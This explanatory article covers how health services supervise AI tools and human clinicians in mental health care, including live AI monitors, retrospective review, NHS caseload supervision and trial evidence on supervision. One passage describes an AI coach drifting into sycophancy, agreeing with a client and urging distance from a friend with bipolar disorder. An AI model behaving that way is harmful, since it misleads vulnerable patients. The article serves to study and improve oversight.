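# Human oversight of AI in clinical care: supervision, case review and escalation in mental health services

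## What supervising an AI in clinical care means

Human oversight of AI in clinical care means that health professionals check, correct and answer for the output of AI systems that talk to patients or help to treat them. Most of these systems now run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce fluent answers to whatever a person types. Clinicians were answering for other people's work long before AI. A senior psychologist, for example, may be accountable for patients she rarely meets, because trainees, nurses and support workers see them on her behalf. Health services manage this through clinical supervision, case review and escalation.

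Clinical supervision is a formal arrangement in which a qualified professional reviews and guides another's work with patients and shares responsibility for it. The Society of Radiographers, a British professional body, notes in a statement on supervision that the term has no single agreed definition, and uses the Department of Health's description of a formal process of support and learning. In *Understanding clinical supervision*, the ANMF Victorian Branch, an Australian nursing union, attributes the confusion to the term itself, which literally means overseeing someone's clinical work but in psychotherapy and mental health nursing refers as much to reflection and the development of skill. A nurse who spends an hour talking through a difficult patient is in supervision, even if nobody has inspected her work. People who speak of supervising an AI mean overseeing its work.

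In case review, someone other than the person treating a patient examines that patient's records and progress. For example, a team leader might check the record of every patient who has not improved after six weeks, whether or not the therapist asked for help. Escalation means passing a patient or a decision to someone with more skill or authority, or to an emergency service. For example, a support worker who hears a patient mention a suicide plan might ring the duty psychiatrist.

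How closely supervisors check a therapist's work depends largely on the therapist's stage of training. Robert Levenson, an expert the American Academy of Arts and Sciences consulted for *AI and Mental Health Care*, points out that supervisors double-check the work of many trainee therapists but rarely do so once training ends. A rule that a clinician must read everything an AI writes would therefore subject the AI to more scrutiny than most qualified therapists receive.

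### Doing, being responsible and being accountable

In everyday speech, people don't distinguish between doing a task, being responsible for it and being accountable for it, and much of the confusion about AI in clinics starts there. The *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019), issued jointly by the American Nurses Association (ANA) and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), distinguish between them. Suppose a nurse delegates a wound dressing to a trained care assistant. The assistant does the task and, having agreed to take it on, is responsible for doing it correctly and reporting anything unusual. The nurse remains accountable for the patient, which means she must answer for the decision to delegate, the follow-up and the care as a whole. She may not delegate clinical reasoning or nursing judgement.

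British professional bodies differ on how far accountability extends after delegation. The Royal College of Nursing, in *Accountability and Delegation*, tells nurses that they remain accountable for the delegated task, and even for the decisions of the people they delegate to. The General Medical Council, in *Delegation and referral*, holds doctors accountable for less. Doctors are accountable for the decision to delegate, the instructions, the steps taken to keep the patient safe and, if they are the responsible clinician, the patient's overall management. If they followed the guidance, they are not accountable for what the colleague then did or failed to do.

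That division assumes a colleague who can accept responsibility and explain her actions when asked. Software can do the task but cannot accept responsibility for it, so someone else must take the share that a doctor may normally hand over. The General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* assigns part of that share to the people who create, test and update a tool, whether developers, employers or doctors, and leaves doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using it. However, the Professional Standards Authority's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still lists as an open question who is ethically and legally responsible when a wrong AI recommendation reaches a service user and causes harm.

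The accountable clinician, then, is the licensed professional who must answer for a decision about a patient, whoever or whatever prepared it.

### The jobs AI does, and who answers for each

AI does five main kinds of work in mental health care, and the accountable clinician is much harder to identify in some than in others.

Note drafting is the simplest case. Psychologists already use AI to write progress notes, as the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026), and the clinician who puts the note in the record is responsible for it. AI scribes, programs that turn a session into notes, become decision support when they also suggest next steps for the client, and the Australian Psychological Society has published a warning that some now do.

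In decision support, the software proposes a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a treatment, and a clinician decides. Professional bodies agree that the clinician is accountable for that decision. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care*, for example, holds doctors responsible for all their clinical decisions, whatever tool they consulted.

Intake software questions patients before a first appointment, and triage software sorts them by urgency. The clinician who receives the patient is accountable for what follows but may not have seen the AI's work. In a general medicine study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults described their symptoms to AMIE, a Google system, in the days before an urgent care visit. The clinic's staff then received a transcript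 and summary. In 16 of 60 completed surveys, clinicians reported having had no chance to read either one before the appointment. Triage can leave even less oversight, since a patient whom the software ranks as low priority may not yet have a clinician.

An AI coach lets patients practise skills and reflect between therapy sessions. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) describe such a coach after about 350,000 conversations at Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists. The coach is instructed not to diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan, guide trauma work or handle a crisis. The therapist receives alerts and can read her patients' conversations or switch the coach off. She is plainly accountable for the therapy, but it is less clear whether she is also accountable for a single bad reply from the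 coach, since the company's psychologists wrote the instructions and its own reviewers check the results.

In therapeutic conversation, the AI itself delivers the treatment. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences reasons that if such a system counts as therapy, the human in charge is the licensed clinician who prescribes it, monitors its effect and manages any harm. Using it without a clinician would resemble taking an over-the-counter medicine, and the Academy observes that some widely available chatbots are already used this way without approval or rigorous testing. A person who confides in a general-purpose chatbot at home has no accountable clinician, though some American states now restrict AI therapy by law.

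### Before, during and after

In prior review, a clinician checks the AI's output before it reaches the patient. In live monitoring, a person or a second program follows the conversation as it happens and can interrupt it. Retrospective review means examining past conversations or decisions, either all of them or a sample.

The AMIE study used unusually intensive live monitoring. A physician watched every chat through a shared screen, with her camera and microphone off. She was to stop a chat if the patient asked, or if she saw immediate danger to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the exchange, or potential for clinical harm. Afterwards she spoke with the patient and corrected any errors. Brodeur and colleagues report that none of the 100 chats needed stopping. This is weak reassurance for mental health care. The team excluded patients whose main complaint was psychiatric,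 because nobody had validated AMIE for them, and those who took part knew that a doctor was watching.

At Grow Therapy, software monitors conversations as they happen. A second language model assesses each client message while the first prepares a reply. If the second model detects a serious concern, the software pauses the conversation, shows crisis line details and notifies the therapist. Afterwards, another model scores every conversation, and clinicians read a subset weighted towards safety events, low scores and unusually long exchanges, along with a random sample of unflagged conversations.

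The engineering term human-in-the-loop describes prior review, in which a person must review or approve each AI output before it takes effect. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the AI acts without approval while people monitor it, handle flagged cases and can stop it. This requires live monitoring, usually with retrospective review as well. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), following a taxonomy by Baum and Laux, treats the two arrangements as different in kind. No output can be produced without the person in the loop, whereas a person on the loop is outside the process that produces the output but can prevent, modify or override it. Retrospective review alone barely meets the second description, because someone reading last month's transcripts cannot override any of them and can only change or shut down the system for later patients.

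Many writers use the terms more loosely. Rizzo, Mozgai and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Consensus Best Practices for the Safe, Ethical, and Effective Design*, call an arrangement human-in-the-loop if professionals remain the primary decision-makers. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) uses the label for a scheme in which the software answers low-stress messages alone, a moderator reviews moderate-stress ones and a professional steps in for the highest-stress ones. A service's promise of a human in the loop therefore means little unless the service also explains what that person reads and when.

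Experts also disagree about which arrangement is safer. Scult and colleagues argue that reading every output fails at scale because people struggle to stay alert for rare events beyond about half an hour and tend to accept a machine's suggestions without adequate checking (automation bias). Their argument deserves attention, but three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, whose product depends on the alternative. The other two are at Stanford University. Of the experts the American Academy of Arts and Sciences consulted, Arthur Kleinman wants a human always in the loop, while Hank Greely would drop the requirement wherever solid evidence shows that AI does as well alone.

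### One message, three arrangements

Imagine a woman in treatment for anxiety who uses an AI coach between sessions. Late one night she writes that she can't sleep again, that she took two extra tablets, same as last night, and that at least it all goes quiet for a while. The software drafts a warm reply with a breathing exercise and advice about screens at bedtime, but no question about the tablets.

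Under prior review, the draft waits in a queue until a clinician reads it alongside the message. She can still delete the draft, ask which tablets and how many, telephone the woman or send help. But if nobody is working until the queue opens at eight in the morning, the woman gets neither poor advice nor help overnight. The clinician may also miss the draft's fault, because what it says is good but a question is missing. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy warns that an omission is invisible to a psychologist who cannot name what is missing. A tired clinician on her hundredth draft might well approve it.

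A human supervisor monitoring live reads the reply at about the same moment as the patient. She can break in and ask about the tablets, but she cannot take the reply back. In the Grow Therapy design, software does the monitoring, and what happens next depends on how a second model classifies the message. If it detects a serious concern, the conversation pauses before the reply goes out and the therapist, who may be asleep, receives an alert. If it classifies the message as ordinary insomnia, the reply goes out and no human sees anything that night. The woman has not mentioned dying, so the classification depends heavily on the context available to the model and on where the service has set its threshold. Thresholds also change. Scult and colleagues recount that the company recalibrated its system after reviewers found that panic-like symptoms were sending clients to crisis resources unnecessarily.

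Under retrospective review, a clinician may open the transcript the following Tuesday. She may never open it, because a short, pleasant exchange that scored high for empathy could reach her only through the random sample. If she does read it, she has a fuller view than anyone else, with both nights of extra tablets on one page. She can ring the woman, tell the therapist and have the coach's instructions rewritten so that the next mention of extra doses prompts a question, but she is too late to change what happened on Thursday night.

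### Why mental health is a hard case

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses was meant for discussion with a clinician at a later visit, which left time to correct a mistake before anyone acted on it. Psychotherapy often leaves no such time, because therapists treat patients through conversation. A therapeutic chatbot's reply is already part of the treatment when the patient reads it, so a harmful reply can be kept from the patient only if someone reviews it first or an automatic check holds it back.

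Harm can also build over many turns, none of which looks alarming alone. Scult and colleagues give a mock conversation in which a client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder. The coach sympathises and asks what happened. Within a few replies it calls the friendship unhealthy and suggests distance, and it ends by assuring the client that she is right to protect herself. An automated evaluator marked the conversation unacceptable on three counts, including sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. The company's reviewers found the same pattern in real use. A clinician approving one reply at a time could easily have passed the early ones, so it matters whether she sees a single message or the whole conversation.

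Supervisors also need something to check an AI's output against. Daniel Barron, a psychiatrist who also contributed to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication, contrasts his field with cardiology and oncology, where doctors can measure blood pressure or tumour volume. In psychiatry, clinicians do most of the sensing and interpreting themselves. Brodeur and colleagues could compare AMIE's suggestions with the diagnosis in the patient's chart eight weeks later, and found that diagnosis among the suggestions in 90% of cases. Supervisors can't check a reply to a frightened person this way, because the chart doesn't show what the right reply would have been.

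The nearest substitutes are questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, which scores depression from 0 to 27, and the GAD-7, which scores anxiety from 0 to 21. Both rely on the patient's own answers. They can show that someone is getting worse, but not which sentence caused the decline. Automated scoring still depends on clinical judgement. Grow Therapy, for example, validates its evaluator against ratings by human reviewers.

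## How supervision and case review are specified for human staff

NHS Talking Therapies, England's public talking therapy programme for adults with depression and anxiety disorders, centres its supervision on two questionnaires, the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. Patients complete both at every session, and supervisors begin with the scores. The programme was called Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) until 2023. It saw 1.24 million people in 2022–23 and gave over 664,000 of them a course of treatment, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018, last updated March 2024).

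Patients with milder problems usually start with a psychological wellbeing practitioner, who helps them work through self-help materials, often by telephone. Trainees need no clinical background. The *National Curriculum for Psychological Wellbeing Practitioner (PWP) Programmes* (2022) sets 45 days of teaching and directed practice, usually spread over a year of work in a service. In *Reach Out* (2010), the national manual for these practitioners' supervisors, Richards, Chellingsworth and colleagues expected each practitioner to complete treatment with around 250 patients a year. The manual sets out the supervision method step by step, and the University of Sheffield's *PWP Supervisor's Handbook* (2023) still reprints its rules.

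### Stepped care

The programme uses stepped care, which Richards and colleagues reduce to two principles. Under "least burden", patients receive the least demanding treatment that can be expected to work. For someone with mild depression, this might mean a workbook and some short phone calls. Under "self-correction", the service checks each patient's progress and changes the intensity if the treatment isn't helping. Stepping up means moving a patient from low-intensity work with a practitioner to high-intensity treatment, such as a full course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). NHS England wants people with more severe depression, post-traumatic stress disorder or social anxiety disorder to skip the lower step and start with high-intensity treatment.

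Self-correction works only if someone notices that a treatment has failed. Richards and colleagues complain that clinicians often judge this in an ad hoc and subjective way. They propose case management supervision, a frequent, structured review of a worker's whole caseload in which fixed criteria, rather than the worker's choice, determine which patients are discussed. Under *IAPT Supervision Guidance* (Turpin and Wheeler, 2011), practitioners use these weekly sessions to discuss any decision to step a patient up, discharge them or refer them to a specialist service.

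### The weekly hour

Each practitioner has at least one hour of individual case management supervision a week. It is in the timetable whether or not she thinks she needs it. She begins with the total number of patients on her caseload, so that the supervisor can judge whether she is coping. Under the rules in *Reach Out*, she then presents every patient who meets at least one of these criteria:

- The patient is new.
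- Four weeks have passed since the last discussion of the patient.
- The patient's level of risk is above a set threshold.
- The patient's score is above a set threshold, ordinarily 15 or more on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7.
- The patient is overdue for an appointment, or the practitioner hasn't been in touch recently.
- The practitioner wants help with the patient.

The figure of 15 comes from the instructions for examining trainees. The general list includes only a predetermined threshold, so services choose their own.

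Each criterion identifies patients whom the others miss. For example, a woman with disabling social anxiety may score low on the GAD-7 because, as NHS England explains, she avoids the situations she fears. Her score would not meet the threshold, but her case still comes up every four weeks. A man who stops answering the phone produces no new scores, so his missed appointment has to alert the supervisor. The last criterion allows practitioners to raise patients who worry them despite reassuring scores.

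For each patient, the practitioner gives a brief history covering age, gender, the main problem and when it began, the level of risk, earlier episodes and treatment, current scores, other conditions, employment, treatment from other professionals, and any cultural, language or disability needs. She also reports the plan and what she has done so far. If treatment is under way, she adds the number and length of contacts, the patient's response, the scores from each session and the alternatives, including stepping up. If the patient has dropped out of contact, she reports how often, when and by what means she tried to reach him. The times matter because three calls on weekday mornings are unlikely to reach someone who works days.

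The practitioner and supervisor then agree a plan for that patient before moving on to the next. Richards and colleagues prefer the supervisor to enter the plan in the record, then sign and date it, because this makes later audit easier. If a patient deteriorates after two months of self-help, an investigator can see who agreed to continue it and when. Some software adds the supervisor's signature and the date automatically, but this is weaker evidence that she thought about the case.

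A warehouse worker, for example, might have a first PHQ-9 score of 15. His practitioner discusses him in supervision in his first week because he is new, and the supervisor agrees to behavioural activation, in which patients gradually schedule activities they have been avoiding. His score drops to 12, which encourages the practitioner, but NHS England counts a PHQ-9 change as reliable only from six points, so the drop may be noise. After four weeks his score is back at 15, and he meets two criteria for discussion in supervision, the scheduled review and the score. The supervisor asks whether he has been doing the planned activities. He has done them every week, so they agree to offer him high-intensity therapy. If he had never started them, they might have tried another low-intensity treatment first.

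A patient who is stepped up to more intensive treatment may have to join a waiting list. Turpin and Wheeler ask for a clear agreement on whether the practitioner will keep in touch with the patient during the wait, and on how that contact will be supervised. Otherwise, the patient could be without an active clinician just after two professionals have agreed that more help is needed.

### Why the worker does not choose

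In the training film that accompanies *Reach Out*, the practitioner selects her own cases for supervision. Richards and colleagues nevertheless strongly advise supervisors to have software select them automatically, which they call "by far the most effective and safest way". They cite no trial comparing the two methods, but their reasoning is persuasive. A practitioner with dozens of patients can easily forget one, particularly a quiet, polite patient who is not improving.

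A therapist may also have reasons not to mention a client in supervision. Turpin and Wheeler cite a 2004 article by the psychotherapy researcher Ladany, who reported that some therapists fail to disclose difficulties that might reflect poorly on their competence. They add that clients who appear straightforward may still have a problem the therapist has missed. Even an honest therapist would not know to ask for help with that problem.

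Software only partly removes this dependence on the practitioner. It can put the warehouse worker on the list, but the practitioner still describes what happened in his sessions, and she can leave out the moment when he seemed to give up. This is why the University of Sheffield advises supervisors not to rely on trainees' verbal reports. Its supervisors must rate six of each trainee's sessions with real patients, live or from recordings. The trainee must pass all six, and leaving out risk is an automatic fail.

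The examination in *Reach Out* gives little weight to choosing cases for supervision. Trainees receive a portfolio of at least 20 cases and must find the 10 to 12 that need supervision, but this counts for only 5% of the mark, compared with 40% for discussing the cases and 30% for shared decision making. Those weights make sense if software will select the cases, but they are harder to justify for a trainee whose service has no such software, because the patients she overlooks will not be discussed in supervision.

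### Three minutes a patient

The weekly hour of supervision allows little time for each patient. A practitioner who treats 250 patients a year, for about 12 weeks each, has nearly 60 at any one time, so four-weekly review alone brings up about 15 a week. If five more meet another criterion, such as being new or having missed an appointment, the supervisor has 20 patients to discuss in 60 minutes, or three minutes each. The compressed history has about a dozen items, so the practitioner would have 15 seconds for each item and no time left for a decision.

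Applying the score criterion strictly makes this worse. If 20 of the 60 patients score 15 or more and are discussed every week until they improve, and the other 40 are discussed every four weeks, the supervisor has 30 patients to discuss each week and two minutes for each. High scores are not unusual in this service. NHS England reports an average PHQ-9 score of 17.2 among patients treated mainly for depression, though this includes patients who go straight to high-intensity therapy. Lowering the threshold would identify more patients who may need help, but the supervisor would have less time to discuss each one.

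Good software saves some of that time. A supervisor who can see a graph of the patient's scores doesn't need to hear them read out, and she can spend 20 seconds on a patient who is clearly recovering. Even so, she may notice in three minutes that a treatment isn't working, but she can rarely find out why in that time.

Practitioners therefore have separate clinical skills supervision for at least an hour a fortnight, often in a group. They discuss a few cases in depth, listen to recordings and practise techniques. The supervisor also watches for what Richards and colleagues call "medium-intensity creep", in which a practitioner starts to improvise therapy she hasn't trained to give. For example, she might spend a session exploring a patient's childhood when the plan was to work on his sleep. The patient may enjoy the session, and his scores wouldn't necessarily reveal the change.

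Trainees receive more supervision. The *National Curriculum for Psychological Wellbeing Practitioner (PWP) Programmes* requires them to complete at least 80 hours of patient contact and at least 40 hours of supervision, split equally between case management and clinical skills.

### What the NHS requires now

The supervision section of NHS England's current manual keeps the hours specified in *Reach Out* but not all of its detailed criteria.

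| | *Reach Out* (2010) | NHS England's manual (2024 update) |
|---|---|---|
| Case management supervision | One hour a week, individual | One hour a week, individual |
| Clinical skills supervision | One hour a fortnight, individual or group | One hour a fortnight, in a group of no more than 12 |
| Review of every patient | At least every four weeks | "Over a period of several weeks" |
| Score that triggers discussion | Ordinarily 15 or more on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 | No figure given |
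| Order of discussion | Set by fixed criteria | Set by need |

NHS England refers services to separate guidance for more detail, so they may still apply the older thresholds. It also still lists routine review of risk and clinical practice for all patients, not just selected ones, as one of the purposes of supervision. But "need" is a matter of judgement, and under the national curriculum trainees and their supervisors determine it together. This gives workers back some of the choice that Richards and colleagues wanted to remove. A worker's judgement may well be better than a fixed score for deciding which patients should come first, but it is less useful for finding patients whom neither the worker nor the supervisor has thought about.

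The biggest change is that NHS England now tells clinicians to stop sorting patients into low, medium and high risk, and wants a safety plan for every patient. Among people in contact with mental health services who died by suicide, staff had rated four in five as low risk at the most recent contact. A rule that sent only high-risk patients' cases to a supervisor would have missed most of them. This is a strong argument against using risk ratings as the main way to decide which cases a supervisor reviews.

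Part-time staff may have shorter supervision sessions, but must have them as often as full-time staff because their patients' conditions can change just as quickly. Case management supervisors must not also be the practitioner's line manager. NHS England recommends that supervisors have two years' qualified experience of the treatments they supervise, and sets a minimum of 12 months. Services must also have a way to act on worrying questionnaires that patients return from home, even if the patient then misses the appointment, because the weekly supervision hour would often come too late.

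### How close the supervisor stands

American hospitals supervise residents, doctors in specialist training, under rules that focus on where the supervisor is while the resident works. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) defines three levels. Under the definition in force in February 2024, recorded in NYMC's *GME Policy on Supervision of Residents*, direct supervision requires the supervising physician to be physically present for the key portions of the encounter or to follow it live through suitable telecommunication technology. Under indirect supervision, the supervisor does not have to watch or listen but must be immediately available for guidance and able to step in. Under oversight, the supervisor reviews the encounter afterwards and gives feedback.

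A psychiatry resident who assesses patients after an overdose is supervised less closely as her training progresses. At first her supervisor sits in on the interview. Later the supervisor works down the corridor and comes if called. Eventually the resident sees the patient alone, and the supervisor goes through the case with her that afternoon. This last arrangement is retrospective review, and the resident may have sent the patient home before it takes place.

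In 2017, ACGME's *Common Program Requirements Section VI Implementation Dates* still defined direct supervision as physical presence with the resident and patient, but a supervisor who follows the interview by video can now qualify, much as physicians watched the AMIE chats remotely. Individual specialties set their own limits on this. ACGME updated its summary of those limits for July 2026, according to the Alliance for Academic Internal Medicine's *ACGME Shares Updated and Streamlined Requirement-Related Documents* (2026). ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) mention a pending major revision, and ACGME published a draft with tracked changes in September 2026.

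According to LSU GME's *X.A. Supervision and Accountability*, first-year residents start under direct supervision and move to indirect supervision once they have demonstrated the necessary skills. During indirect supervision on hospital wards, a supervising physician must be immediately available to come in person. ACGME requires the program director and faculty to decide how much authority each resident has as they progress. An LSU GME template sets the level of supervision by year of training and by setting, with separate grids for outpatient clinics, consultations, operating rooms and procedures. A third-year resident could therefore work under oversight in clinic and under direct supervision in the operating room on the same day.

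Year of training is a crude guide to what someone can do, so the entrustment scale, developed by the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate, sets supervision separately for each task. At the lowest level, the trainee may only observe. She then does the task with a supervisor in the room, next with a supervisor who can come quickly, and after that without supervision. At the highest level, she supervises others. A psychiatric resident's teachers might let her take a history alone but require a supervisor in the room when she decides whether to detain someone. She moves up a level on a task when her teachers have seen enough of her work on it to trust her at that level, and success at one task doesn't automatically reduce supervision of another.

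Neither approach ensures that a supervisor hears about every patient. A resident under indirect supervision has to recognise that she needs help and then ask for it. The English method was designed to avoid this weakness, but its supervisors usually hear about a session days later. A service that wants both protections has to fund both, as the English programme does when it adds observed sessions to the weekly review.

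### A psychiatrist for the whole caseload

Collaborative care brings the weekly caseload review into general practice. A care manager, often a nurse or social worker, keeps in touch with patients who have depression or anxiety and tracks their questionnaire scores in a shared register. A psychiatrist, who may never meet most of the patients, regularly reviews the register with the care manager, focuses on patients who aren't improving, and suggests changes. The patient's own doctor decides whether to follow the advice and writes any prescription.

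The English method is similar because Richards and colleagues developed their supervision materials from early work by Wayne Katon and Greg Simon at the University of Washington, along with experience at an IAPT demonstration site in Doncaster. According to Turpin and Wheeler, supervisors in Doncaster reviewed each patient at least once every four weeks, and the service relied heavily on software to make sure nobody was overlooked.

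A psychiatrist can advise on far more patients this way than she could see in person, but she depends on scores and on the care manager's description. If a man's depression isn't responding to a second antidepressant, the register shows this clearly and she can suggest a third. However, if he is in the early stages of bipolar disorder and nobody has asked about periods of unusual energy, she won't learn of them from the register or the care manager, and another antidepressant may harm him. The design works best when she can also arrange to see the few patients whose cases don't make sense from the scores and description alone.

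Medicare, the American public insurer for older and disabled people, uses some of the same terms to decide which services it will pay for when a doctor's staff deliver them. Under general supervision, the doctor directs the work overall but need not be present. Under direct supervision, she must be immediately available to help. Only personal supervision requires her to be in the room. If a service promises "direct supervision", that could therefore mean the doctor is watching the patient or is busy with someone else.

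### From the manual to the clinic

Manuals and accreditation rules are good evidence of how supervision is meant to work, but not of whether it happens that way. *Reach Out*, for example, specifies that a quiet patient should come to a supervisor's attention within four weeks. That may not happen if the supervisor is on leave, the software is out of date, or the supervisor signs 20 plans in the last five minutes of the hour.

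Training courses collect some evidence of practice. Supervisors of University of Sheffield trainees sign off each supervision record as accurate, and trainees must record a routine case management session, transcribe extracts and analyse them. The university doesn't collect the recording, so its examiners see only the extracts. The handbook also provides for cases in which staff suspect that a trainee has fabricated clinical sessions. Accreditation relies on less direct evidence of practice. According to Turpin and Wheeler, the British Association for Behavioural and Cognitive Psychotherapies required 25 hours of each kind of supervision from practitioners who wanted individual accreditation. A log of those hours proves attendance, but it doesn't show whether the supervisor challenged doubtful plans.

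Services could check more directly, because the software that selects cases also holds the date of each patient's last review. A manager could count how many patients had gone more than four weeks without one, then listen to a few recorded supervision sessions to find out what happened when patients did come up. Even perfect compliance would not show whether those patients recovered faster. Turpin and Wheeler, who made supervision central to the programme, described the research evidence for that as modest and in its infancy.

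## Whether supervising human clinicians improves care

Turpin and Wheeler described the research on supervision as modest in 2011. Schreyer and colleagues (2025) believe their review, *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy*, was the first to pool the trials. They screened more than 15,000 titles and abstracts and found 32 studies of supervision for people who deliver psychotherapy, 16 of them randomised trials. Only seven trials reported patients' symptoms in a form they could combine.

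In those seven trials, patients whose therapists received the supervision being tested had slightly fewer symptoms than the comparison patients, a difference of 0.24 standard deviations. If patients' PHQ-9 scores had a standard deviation of six points, this would be about a point and a half. The 95% confidence interval ran from zero to 0.48, so the true effect could be worthwhile or zero. Schreyer and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as very low because of the risk of bias, the inconsistent results and the imprecise estimate.

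Supervision had larger effects on the therapists. Compared with passive controls, such as no supervision, supervised therapists scored 0.95 standard deviations higher on competence and 1.12 higher on therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between therapist and patient. Both differences almost disappeared when researchers compared one form of supervision with another. Each figure is rough because it comes from three or four comparisons. The results suggest that therapists learn more with some supervision than with none, but they give a service little reason to prefer one method.

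Schreyer and colleagues left out studies of case managers and lay counsellors, so their estimate may not apply to England's weekly caseload review, which usually covers workers with much less training than the therapists in these trials.

### From better therapy to better outcomes

The most encouraging trial, and one of the oldest, is reported in *Clinical supervision* (Bambling, King and colleagues, 2006). It studied 103 people having brief treatment for major depression. The therapists of 34 patients had supervision that focused on what was happening in the relationship with the patient, and the therapists of another 31 had supervision that focused on specific skills for building that relationship. The therapists of the remaining 38 had no supervision.

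Depression fell in all three groups, but it fell further in the two supervised groups. Snowdon, Leggat and Taylor (2017), in *Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care*, calculated an advantage of 0.76 standard deviations for one kind of supervision and 0.50 for the other. Fewer supervised patients dropped out, according to *Empirical research in clinical supervision*, a systematic review. However, the groups were small, and the confidence interval around the lower figure ran from 0.02 to 0.99. The groups also differed after the first session, before a supervisor could have noticed that a patient wasn't improving and suggested a different approach, so case review can't explain that early difference.

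Later trials show that supervision can make clinicians more skilled without improving their patients' outcomes. Martino and colleagues (2016) compared ordinary supervision with supervision in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a patient's own reasons for change. Counsellors supervised in motivational interviewing became more competent, but their patients' days of abstinence from their main drug were almost identical to those in the other group, and the new supervision cost more. Across the health professions, Snowdon and colleagues found that supervision improved the process of care in 12 of 14 studies but patients' health in only three of six. Two of those three, including Bambling's trial, were studies of mental health professionals. In one of the six, hospital teams gave better chest compressions to adults in cardiac arrest after debriefing sessions, but the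 patients were no more likely to recover good brain function. A similar study of children did find that patients were more likely to recover good brain function.

In psychotherapy, it isn't clear that the skills supervisors measure are the ones that help patients. Schreyer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Webb and colleagues that found no relationship between patients' outcomes and either a therapist's competence or her adherence to the treatment method. A smaller meta-analysis by Zarafonitis and colleagues found a weak link between competence and outcomes. A supervisor could therefore get a therapist to follow the manual more closely without improving her patients' outcomes.

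In an unusual design that bears directly on case review, Andersson and colleagues randomised which patients therapists discussed in supervision, rather than which therapists received it. The discussed patients did no better than the others. One explanation is that therapists applied what they learned to all their patients, which would hide a real benefit. But if supervision worked mainly by correcting individual patients' treatment plans, the discussed patients should still have improved more. The result fits supervision that teaches therapists, or has no effect, better than supervision that corrects individual plans.

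### Watching more closely

Hospital wards allow a more direct test of oversight, because researchers can vary how much a senior doctor watches. *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety, and Resident Education*, by Kathleen Finn and colleagues (2018), reports a nine-month trial on a general medical service. Twenty-two attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, each spent one period joining the residents' work rounds on patients already in hospital and another period available but not on those rounds, in random order.

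Across 1,259 patients, Finn's team counted 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days when attendings joined the rounds and 107.6 when they didn't. The rate was about 15% lower with attendings, but this difference could easily have arisen by chance (P = 0.21). Interns, the most junior doctors, spoke for 55 minutes with an attending present and 64 minutes without one. They also felt less efficient and less autonomous when attendings were there. The attendings thought their presence improved care, but the error counts don't clearly support this, so a supervisor's impression of helping is evidently not good evidence that supervision helps.

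Residents could call an attending under both arrangements, so the trial doesn't show that they can do without supervision. Ciarkowski, a hospital physician at the University of Utah who summarised the trial for colleagues, adds that it took place at a single centre whose training program emphasised autonomy. Residents elsewhere might have needed the extra supervision more.

*A Controlled Investigation of Optimal Internal Medicine Ward Team Structure* reports similar results from Harbor-UCLA Medical Center, a public hospital in Los Angeles County. The study tested splitting teams of five trainees per attending into teams of three or two. Doctors on the small teams were happier with the teaching and had more time for patients, but length of stay, readmissions and deaths did not differ. The small teams treated only 184 patients, far too few to detect a modest change in deaths.

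Closer supervision looks more useful during risky procedures. Snowdon and colleagues cite an earlier review that linked it to fewer deaths and other adverse outcomes in surgery and other invasive procedures. A senior surgeon can take over when a junior gets into difficulty, whereas an attending on a ward round may be listening to a plan that was already adequate. The timing of help may matter in emergency departments too. *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department* reports that patients in three Taiwanese hospitals were more likely to return within 72 hours if a resident had worked independently for more than two hours before the senior doctor became involved. Patients fared no worse when the senior doctor became involved after 30 minutes to two hours than when the senior doctor did so earlier. The study was retrospective, so the long delays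 may partly reflect complicated patients or crowded shifts.

In psychotherapy, supervisors can intervene during a session by typing advice onto a screen that only the therapist can see, a method called bug-in-the-eye. Weck and colleagues (2016) compared it with discussing a video of the session afterwards. Therapists who received live advice scored higher on competence and alliance, but the advantage was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for therapists' starting scores, and patients' outcomes didn't differ. The trial had only 42 patients and could have missed a moderate benefit, but it doesn't support the assumption that live monitoring must be better than retrospective review because it is faster.

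### How much the supervisor matters

Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016) examined whether clients do better when their therapists have good supervisors, and found that supervisors accounted for less than 1% of the variance in client outcomes. Knowing who supervised a client's therapist would therefore hardly help predict how much that client improved compared with others. Whipple and colleagues (2020) repeated the study and got the same result, according to *Outcomes framework for supervision*, an article from the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy.

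The researchers compared supervisors with one another, not supervision with no supervision, so the figure does not prove that supervision is useless, as people sometimes conclude. It would also be close to zero if every supervisor were equally helpful. It is better evidence against the idea that a service could transform its results just by finding better supervisors.

The therapist matters more. *Transforming the effectiveness and equity of a psychological therapy service* (James, Saxon and Barkham, 2024) reports that differences between therapists usually account for 5 to 7% of the variance in patient outcomes. In an earlier study, Saxon and Barkham identified 19 therapists whose patients consistently did worse than average, and calculated that 265 more of those patients would have recovered with an average therapist. Supervision should find and help such therapists, and it may sometimes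 do so. But a supervisor who hears only the therapist's own account is unlikely to notice the problem, as is a therapist who has never seen her results compared with anyone else's.

### When the scores raise the alarm

Progress feedback is meant to fill that gap. The software compares each patient's questionnaire scores with an expected recovery curve, which statisticians calculate from the records of earlier patients who started treatment with similar scores. They draw a band around the curve, wide enough to include most of those patients. If a new patient's score is worse than the edge of the band, the software marks her as off track and alerts the therapist.

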